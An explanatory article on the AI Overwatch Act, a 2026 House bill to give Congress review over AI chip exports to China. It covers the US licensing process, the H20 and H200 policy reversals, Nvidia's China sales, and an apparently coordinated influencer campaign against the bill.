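# The AI Overwatch Act: the January 2026 House committee vote on AI chip exports to China

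## US export controls on AI chips before the bill

The AI Overwatch Act is a bill that would give the US Congress a say over sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries it treats as adversaries. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance it, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The vote mattered because a Republican-majority committee was opposing a Republican president. A few weeks earlier, Donald Trump had decided to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China, a decision the licensing system left to the executive branch.

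A bill introduced in the House goes to the committee in charge of its subject, which for export controls is Foreign Affairs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. If the vote succeeds, documents such as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) list the bill as "ordered favorably reported to the House". House leaders decide whether the full House votes on it. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A bill that has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends, in this case in early January 2027, dies. Leaders can also fold it into a larger bill that Congress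 is sure to pass, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. On the evening of January 21, only 45 of the House's 435 members had voted on the AI Overwatch Act, so China Economic Review's headline, *US House passes bill to give Congress authority over Nvidia exports* (2026), was wrong.

### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. AI companies use them for training and inference. In training, thousands of linked chips process huge datasets and adjust a model's parameters step by step, so training speed depends on how fast the chips calculate and how fast the links between them are. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer users. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters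 from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. Nvidia later made use of this difference in a chip for China.

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips but do not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei and Cambricon. Khawam (2026) argues in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that China's larger problem is quantity, because its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want. According to Khawam, nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200 would be roughly twice China's expected production in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 450,000. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, has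 called the shortage "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI".

American policy is one cause of the shortage. The United States restricts the sale of chipmaking machines to China and has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. These controls have gaps. New rules take time to write, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) warns that Chinese companies may be able to stockpile chips and machines if they anticipate them. It also cites experts who say that Huawei had its Ascend AI chips made in Chinese plants that the US government knew about and had not blacklisted.

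### How an export license works

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated most decisions about exports to the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, enacted as part of that year's defense bill, is the legal basis for controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) recounts that Congress had let the previous law, from 1979, lapse, and that presidents had used emergency powers to keep the controls in force since 1994, except during one ten-month renewal. The 2018 act has no expiration date. Weapons come under a separate law, the Arms Export Control Act, and the State Department licenses their export.

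The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the dual-use system. It maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled product a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people, including Huawei. Exporters need a license to supply them with listed goods.

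The rules also apply outside the United States. They cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users inside a foreign country. They also cover certain products that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, so a chip that has never left Asia can require an American license.

An export license permits the sale of a stated item to stated parties for a stated use. After a company applies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines the item, the use, the reliability of everyone involved and any intelligence about them. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may also review any application, and a department that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case goes through successively higher levels of appeal. *Part 750*, the BIS regulation on license processing, sets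 a deadline for each level and allows five days to file each appeal. The deadlines add up to 90 days.

| Step | Who acts | Latest day after registration |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendation to approve or deny | Defense, State and Energy | 39 |
| Decision if they disagree | Chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency body | 53 |
| First appeal, by majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy, at assistant secretary level | 69 |
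| Second appeal, by majority vote | Export Administration Review Board: the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 85 |
| Last appeal | The president | Filed by day 90, with no deadline for a decision |

In practice a case can take much longer. The review period pauses while officials check a buyer on site, while another government prepares assurances about how the goods will be used, or whenever the applicant agrees to a delay.

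Congress has no role in this process. The regulation does require the secretaries of Commerce and State to notify the responsible committees 30 days before they license militarily significant goods for a country that the State Department has designated as a supporter of terrorism. It names Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not China.

BIS reviews license applications under policies it publishes for each kind of product and destination. Two of these policies matter for AI chips. Under a "presumption of denial", officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts without presuming an answer. BIS used both in its October 2022 rules for equipment going to advanced chip factories in China. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those of multinational companies got case-by-case review.

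BIS clarified in 2023 that officials may still approve an application under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service. The presumption's main effect may be to discourage companies from applying. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It predicted 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The 2018 act lets BIS make such a change in a final rule, without advance notice or public comment.

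### From the first chip controls to the H20 reversal

During Trump's first term, the government mainly targeted individual Chinese companies, above all Huawei. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began restricting the technology itself. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced license requirements for high-end chips, computers containing them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also covered chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a license. BIS said China was using such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions.

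The 2022 rules covered Nvidia's two best data center chips, the A100 and the H100. But they applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia cut the data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. These could still compute as fast as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

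The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dated October 17, it dropped connection speed from the test. A chip now needed a license if it exceeded either a threshold for total computing power or a new one for performance density, which relates computing power to the chip's area. The second threshold was meant to stop companies from getting around the first with smaller chips. For some chips just below the thresholds, exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

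In 2023 BIS also extended the chip controls, with a presumption of denial, to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in those places, so that a Chinese firm could not buy through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS moved part of this second requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for licensing chip exports worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which caused confusion about whether Chinese subsidiaries still needed a license. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), describes guidance in which BIS confirmed that they did.

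Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules with the H20, a modified H100. It has fewer processing cores, which put it under both thresholds, but it kept the fast memory that neither threshold measured. This made it weak for training but good for inference. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in about ten weeks at the start of 2025.

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20, too, needed a license for China. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Nvidia (2025) said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". This time the criteria included memory speed. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, an April 15 Reuters story by Nellis and Freifeld, reported that the same restriction applied to AMD's MI308. Formally this was a license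 requirement, but most accounts call it a ban, and Nvidia's financial results support that description. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer expected to use, said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips, and forecast about $8 billion in lost sales for the following quarter.

The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales, and in August it approved both the H20 and the MI308 on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two legal obstacles to such a deal, the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the 2018 act's ban on BIS charging fees for licenses. It also cited former officials who objected that Washington had always refused to bargain over security controls. In May BIS had also told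 makers of chip design software that they needed licenses for China, and it withdrew that requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the H20, and the authorities urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Khawam doubts that security was the real motive and thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better. Nvidia later put its total H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million, a little over one percent of what it had sold in those ten weeks before the ban. In September the Chinese regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had meanwhile said the company planned to sell China chips more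 advanced than the H20.

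## Trump's decision to allow H200 sales and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X. In exchange, the US government would receive a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but Nvidia had not weakened the H200 for the Chinese market as it had the H20. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

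The decision followed a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump allowed sales only to Chinese customers that Washington approved. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese AI systems if they run on American chips.

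### How the fee became a tariff

The earlier 15 percent deal on the H20 conflicted with the bans on export taxes and license fees. The H200 arrangement avoids both bans, at least formally, by collecting the money when a chip enters the United States.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January 2026 BIS rule allows its easier review only for chips exported from the United States, and a laboratory there must test them before they leave. Nvidia therefore brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States, pays a 25 percent tariff on them, has them tested and then ships them to China.

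The legal basis for the tariff is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax or restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule to define which chips it covers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal. The chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, and soon leave again, so an opponent could argue that the charge is really an export tax. Section 232 also requires that imports threaten national security, and an opponent could argue that chips on their way to China do not. In the government's favor, the charge does fall on entry, and courts have usually deferred to presidents on what threatens national security. A lawsuit would also need a plaintiff, and the company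 that pays the tariff may not want to sue because it lobbied for the sales.

### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, the export rules' measure of computing power, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of qualifying chips.

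For these chips, case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). So do sales to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia would thus have a better chance of getting a license for a data center that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs in Beijing than for one it runs in Malaysia.

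To get case-by-case review, the exporter must give BIS nine certifications or commit to submitting them before the chips leave. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies. The last column of the table, which shows who holds the information behind each certification, is an inference from the text.

| Subject | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Product and US sales | Units shipped for use in the United States, the chip's specifications, and the reason for any change to them | Exporter |
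| US supply | Data showing that the sale will delay no US order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and will take no factory capacity from chips for US users | Exporter and its manufacturer |
| Volume cap | Evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of US shipments | Exporter |
| Prohibited uses and users | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no barred party takes part or gets remote access | Mostly the Chinese buyer |
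| Customer checks | The buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures for keeping out barred remote users | Chinese buyer |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela | Chinese buyer |
| Cloud services | Verification that the buyer will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS permission, or give barred parties remote access to them | Chinese buyer |
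| Physical security | A description of security at the buyer's site | Chinese buyer |
| Outside testing | Confirmation that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment, with its name and address | Exporter and laboratory |

The supply condition is strict if officials read it literally. It protects US orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a late delivery of Blackwell chips to an American cloud company could in principle block an H200 sale to China. The regulation softens this by allowing for "normal lead times" and leaves officials to decide what counts as normal.

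The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. It may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, and no company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo may control it. It must confirm that the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the application, and it may do so by testing a sample that it picks from each batch. Testing can catch an exporter who ships a stronger chip under the H200's name, but it doesn't show who will use the chip.

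Officials at BIS and the other reviewing departments can still refuse a license to an exporter who meets all nine conditions.

### How many chips the cap allows

According to the rule's background section, the number of units of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the number its maker has shipped for use in the United States. The regulation itself sets the cap by computing power, comparing the total TPP of the chips going to China with that of the same chips shipped to US customers, counting from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the license application.

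For a single model the two methods give the same answer, because every unit has the same TPP:

units for China × TPP per chip ≤ 0.5 × US units × TPP per chip

The TPP cancels out, so Nvidia can ship up to one chip to China for every two it ships to American customers. If it had shipped one million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China.

The starting date makes the cap looser than an annual quota would be. American customers had been buying H200s since 2024, and all of those purchases counted on the day the rule took effect, so Nvidia could in principle have applied to sell China half of that total at once.

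Under the cap, a chip that Nvidia makes only for China has an allowance of zero because it has no US sales. The H20 falls well below the TPP limit, but Nvidia designed it for China and would have to sell it in the United States too to meet this condition. BIS also says in the rule's summary that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, though the regulatory text does not include that requirement.

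The best-known estimate, from Khawam's March 2026 article, is that the cap allows nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. Khawam does not show the calculation, but the formula implies some of its assumptions. American customers would need to have received about 1.8 million H200-equivalents. Washington would have to license the full amount, and Chinese companies would have to buy it and get permission to import it. The word "equivalent" suggests that the estimate combines several models by computing power. Under the regulation, each model has its own cap, so AMD's unused allowance could not go to Nvidia. If US shipments were only 1.2 million, the figure would fall to 600,000.

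Taken at face value, these figures mean that 900,000 imported chips, added to the roughly 450,000 that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026, would have tripled China's new supply for the year. Khawam judges that amount enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of the time. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap ensures that China gets fewer H200s than American customers have, and those customers can also buy Blackwell and later chips. But it does not limit China's total computing power, which also depends on its own factories, smuggling and chips that need no license.

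### Can BIS enforce the conditions?

Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the certifications face "significant verification challenges", according to Khawam. One difficulty is that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Another is that the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military. Khawam gives the example of Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and which the Defense Department identifies as a "Chinese Military Company".

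Tencent's case also shows a gap in the rule. The certification on military use relies on the export regulations' definition of a military end user and on lists such as the Entity List, but not on the Defense Department's list. A company on that list can therefore still be an eligible buyer, and Washington later approved H200 sales to Tencent.

The rule's text supports the criticism about verification. Five of the nine certifications depend largely or entirely on information from the Chinese buyer. An exporter can collect a description of a data center's security and a list of its cloud customers, but has little means of checking a year later whether either is still accurate. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The regulation sets no schedule of inspections after delivery, though officials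 could add one to an individual license.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, went further, concluding that no policy of exporting AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". On this view, better paperwork would not help, because the chips would strengthen China's AI industry even if every buyer kept its promises. McGuire favors a ban on all AI chip exports to China. That conclusion depends on whether the sales are harmful in themselves, which is a separate question from whether BIS can police them.

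The administration defended the rule mainly by citing its demanding terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed license terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. Lutnick's point has some force for Nvidia, an American company with a great deal to lose, because BIS can audit its shipment records and testing. But Egan and Sanders worried about what buyers in China would do after delivery, and strict terms for Nvidia do not resolve that concern.

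### Beijing limits the imports

The Chinese government was a bigger obstacle to sales than the American rule. Khawam reports that after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. When BIS issued its rule in January, Sacks was already describing China as "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

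Beijing had reasons both to buy and to refuse. Chinese AI developers were short of computing power, and Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200 for training. But the purchases would take business from Chinese chipmakers and deepen the country's dependence on a supplier that Washington had cut off once already. They would also send a 25 percent tariff to the US Treasury. McGuire thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". In January Chinese state media quoted Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in the country's chip industry association, as saying that the aim of imports was "to catch up better".

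Beijing's conduct over the following months looks more like rationing than a ban or a bluff. By early March it had given some large companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Khawam estimated the American cap would allow. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

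### What Nvidia sold in 2026

Nvidia told investors that it had received a US license in February 2026 to ship small numbers of H200s to specific Chinese customers. At that point it had earned nothing from the program and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In its results of February 25, Nvidia (2026) assumed no revenue from data center computing in China for the coming quarter, and it made the same assumption in its next quarterly report.

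Washington meanwhile approved more buyers, and by May it had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Few deliveries followed. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described shipments as negligible.

The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began issuing import licenses case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American license reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten approved companies had the same allowance, the licenses would cover up to a million chips, slightly more than Khawam's estimate of the cap.

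Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the chips still needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. These shipments lend some support to Egan and Sanders's warning about redirected chips, although the reports do not identify the final users.

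The shortage pushed up prices. One of Reuters' sources said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, in mainland China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese companies also turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

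On November 17 Nvidia reported its first substantial sales under the new policy and said they had stopped. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data center products to China in the quarter ending October 25. That was about half of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in ten weeks at the start of 2025, and about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter. If all the sales were of H200s and the 25 percent tariff applied to the full sale price, the Treasury received about $600 million.

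The $2.4 billion is too little to account for the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources believed were in Hong Kong. It would come to $4,000 per chip, while server prices from a year earlier imply more than $35,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy somewhat fewer than 70,000 chips, which is closer to the roughly 10,000 that several companies had each received. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed.

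"We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," Kress said, in Reuters' transcription. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the following quarter, which runs to late January 2027. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests a commercial reason, since Nvidia had little cause to send more chips while Beijing was holding back the ones already there. Politics may also have played a part. Harvey Jones, newly appointed as Nvidia's first chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

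## The bill's introduction, the campaign against it and the committee vote

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 18, 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The committee announced the bill the next day. "Overwatch" is an acronym for a longer title that begins "Oversight of Verified Exports".

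Congress had recently failed to pass another restriction, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, as Khawam recounts.

Mast instead modeled his bill on the procedure Congress has used since 1976 to review foreign arms sales. Under the December 18 version, the administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or the Maduro government in Venezuela. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. This version also set conditions on the sales and provided for faster exports to allies, but it did not yet ban any class of chip outright.

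### Sponsors and supporters

Mast's six original cosponsors were all Republicans, and each chaired a committee or subcommittee relevant to the bill. John Moolenaar of Michigan led the House's select committee on China. Rick Crawford of Arkansas led the Intelligence Committee, and Darin LaHood of Illinois led its subcommittee on cyber issues and the National Security Agency. Young Kim of California, Keith Self of Texas and Bill Huizenga of Michigan chaired subcommittees of Mast's committee, and Huizenga's oversees export controls.

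Crawford stated the disagreement with the White House most plainly. "We must starve China of the compute [computing power] they need to compete," he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025).

The announcement named three supporting organizations: FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank; American Compass, a conservative economic policy group; and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy. By the day of the vote, the committee had added the American Security Fund and Exiger, a supply chain software company, to the list. It called all five "industry groups", although most are policy organizations and none makes chips.

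Democrats on the committee wanted a stricter law. On December 18, the day Mast introduced his bill, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks of New York, introduced a rival bill, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would have prohibited sales of the H200 and other advanced chips to countries of concern. Its cosponsors included Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California and Gabe Amo of Rhode Island. The committee did not take up Meeks's bill before the January vote.

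On December 22, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded records of the H200 decision from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). On January 12, the day before BIS issued its H200 rule, Amo and Meeks wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to object to the sales.

### The hearing of January 14

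Mast had scheduled a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" for January 14. Trump signed the proclamation imposing the 25 percent tariff that day.

Mast argued for the bill in his opening statement, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee as *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). He said the committee already reviews sales of fighter jets, jet engines and missiles, and should do the same for chips that help foreign militaries. He also said Nvidia's products were so good that selling them freely would let China overtake the United States. He claimed, without giving a source, that Chinese factories were "lucky" if 30 of every 100 advanced chips worked.

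All three witnesses wanted to keep strict controls. Two worked for organizations tied to the bill: Matt Pottinger chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Oren Cass founded American Compass. The third, Jon Finer, had been principal deputy national security adviser under Biden. Members therefore heard former officials of both parties oppose the new policy, but had no chance to question anyone who supported it.

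In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) compared selling H200 chips to China to giving it the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He wrote that the chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous drones, and would help Chinese companies compete with American AI developers and cloud providers.

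Pottinger spent most of his testimony rebutting arguments he believed had misled Trump. One was Huang's remark that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in AI. In response, Pottinger cited statements Chinese researchers had made four days earlier at a meeting at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said production capacity was the main bottleneck.

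These remarks are good evidence that Chinese developers were short of chips, since the speakers had little reason to play down their own companies' prospects. They are weaker evidence of what the chips would do for the Chinese military. Pottinger listed military uses but did not estimate how much the H200 would add to any of them.

Pottinger credited "some at Commerce" with trying to limit the damage through the rule's conditions, but called their effort "not nearly enough". He asked Congress to reverse the policy and make the reversal last. Mast's bill of December 18 would have done less, because the administration could still have allowed H200 sales unless Congress voted to block them.

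Cass opened by reading two sentences aloud, and only then said they came from the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan describes "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power as a matter of national security. Cass used it to attack the H200 decision as a departure from Trump's policy, an argument Mast and other Republicans also made a week later. Cass blamed the change on executives who "prioritize short-term profit over the national interest", and argued that chip packaging and fast memory were already scarce, so making chips for China would leave fewer for American buyers. Cass's was the only one of the three witnesses' written statements to endorse the AI Overwatch Act by name.

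In *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, which also did not mention the H200, Finer (2026) argued that Washington should not trade security controls for concessions in other disputes. Finer wrote that Chinese officials had increasingly tried to link chip controls to trade talks and that the Biden administration had refused. Meeks applied this argument to the Trump administration, saying it had used export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China".

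Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, defended the administration's policy before the House Science Committee the same day. He said that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip" and that Nvidia's Blackwell and coming Rubin chips would stay off limits. When Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked about military uses such as nuclear weapon design, Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). His reply addressed whether China could do the work at all, but not Pottinger's worry about how much more of it China could do with better chips.

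One Republican at the science hearing, Rich McCormick of Georgia, welcomed the sales. "I'm glad we've taken off the restrictions," he said, arguing that the sales would keep American technology the standard and help Nvidia and business generally. McCormick also sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee.

### Twelve accounts in 27 hours

The bill attracted little public attention in its first four weeks. Then, on the morning of Thursday, January 15, Brad Parscale, who had managed part of Trump's 2020 campaign, told his 725,000 followers on X that Democrats were lying to House Republicans about it. By the following afternoon, eleven more conservative accounts had attacked the bill. The largest belonged to the activist Laura Loomer, who had 1.8 million followers. The twelve accounts had about 9.2 million followers in total, a figure that counts people once for each account they followed.

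Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, which Tyler Johnston published on January 17, collected the posts and compared their wording. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and took no position on the bill. Johnston counted these similarities:

| Shared wording | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Winning, losing, beating or dominating in the "AI race" | 8 |
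| The bill would "strip" Trump of power, authority or control | 7 |
| Trump's authority as "Commander in Chief" | 4 |
| A "veto" for Democrats or Congress | 4 |
| Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by name | 3 |
| "Never Trumpers" and former Obama or Biden officials | 3 |
| "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | 2 |
| "AI" typed as "Al", with a lowercase L | 2 |

The rows near the top are weak evidence, because politicians of both parties talk about an AI race, and accounts with similar politics often object to a bill in similar terms. The last two rows are much harder to explain by chance. A capital I and a lowercase L look alike on a screen but sit on different keys, so a person is unlikely to make the error when typing "AI" but could easily paste it from someone else's text without noticing. At least some of the accounts were probably working from the same document.

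Several of the posts misdescribed the bill. One account said "a long list of degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it, but every sponsor at that point was a Republican. Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that a Democratic House under Jeffries "could greenlight sales of these chips to China". The bill of December 18 would let Congress block a sale but not approve one that the administration had refused. Jeffries could not have blocked a sale alone either, because a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto. The complaint that the bill would reduce Trump's freedom of action was accurate, though the constitutional argument that some accounts based on it is a separate question.

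#### Who paid, if anyone did

Model Republic suspected Influenceable, a public relations firm that pays conservative influencers to post. In March 2025, the journalist Nick Sortor reported that the firm supplied talking points and offered $1,000 or more per post to attack a plan to stop people from buying soda with food aid. Six of the twelve accounts had apparent links to the firm's earlier work. For instance, Parscale's company was a partner of Influenceable, and two other accounts had disclosed paid partnerships when they promoted a film the firm marketed.

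The next month, Johnston reported in a follow-up, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, that Gentry Gevers, one of the smaller accounts in the January campaign, had worked as a recruiter for Influenceable. Johnston also described a similar burst of posts in late February against a Florida bill on data centers. Ryan Fournier, who had taken part in the January campaign, was among those posting. Johnston still considered the evidence short of "a smoking gun", because the same people may work for several firms or post without pay.

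Johnston made a good case that some of the posts had a common source, but a weaker case that the source was Influenceable. The articles did not establish that anyone paid for these posts or that Nvidia was involved. The case against Nvidia rests on motive, since it stood to lose billions of dollars in sales and had lobbied against the controls. Model Republic sent questions on a Friday night to Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders it could reach, and none of them answered. Loomer has denied, in general terms, taking money for posts.

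### Sacks, Huang and Mast

The most consequential response came from Sacks at the White House, who shared a post by an account called Wall Street Mav and added the word "Correct." The account had written on the evening of January 15 that the bill would "restrict the President's ability to restrict AI chip export controls" and weaken Trump's position against China. It attributed the bill to "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, and singled out Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for hiring some of them.

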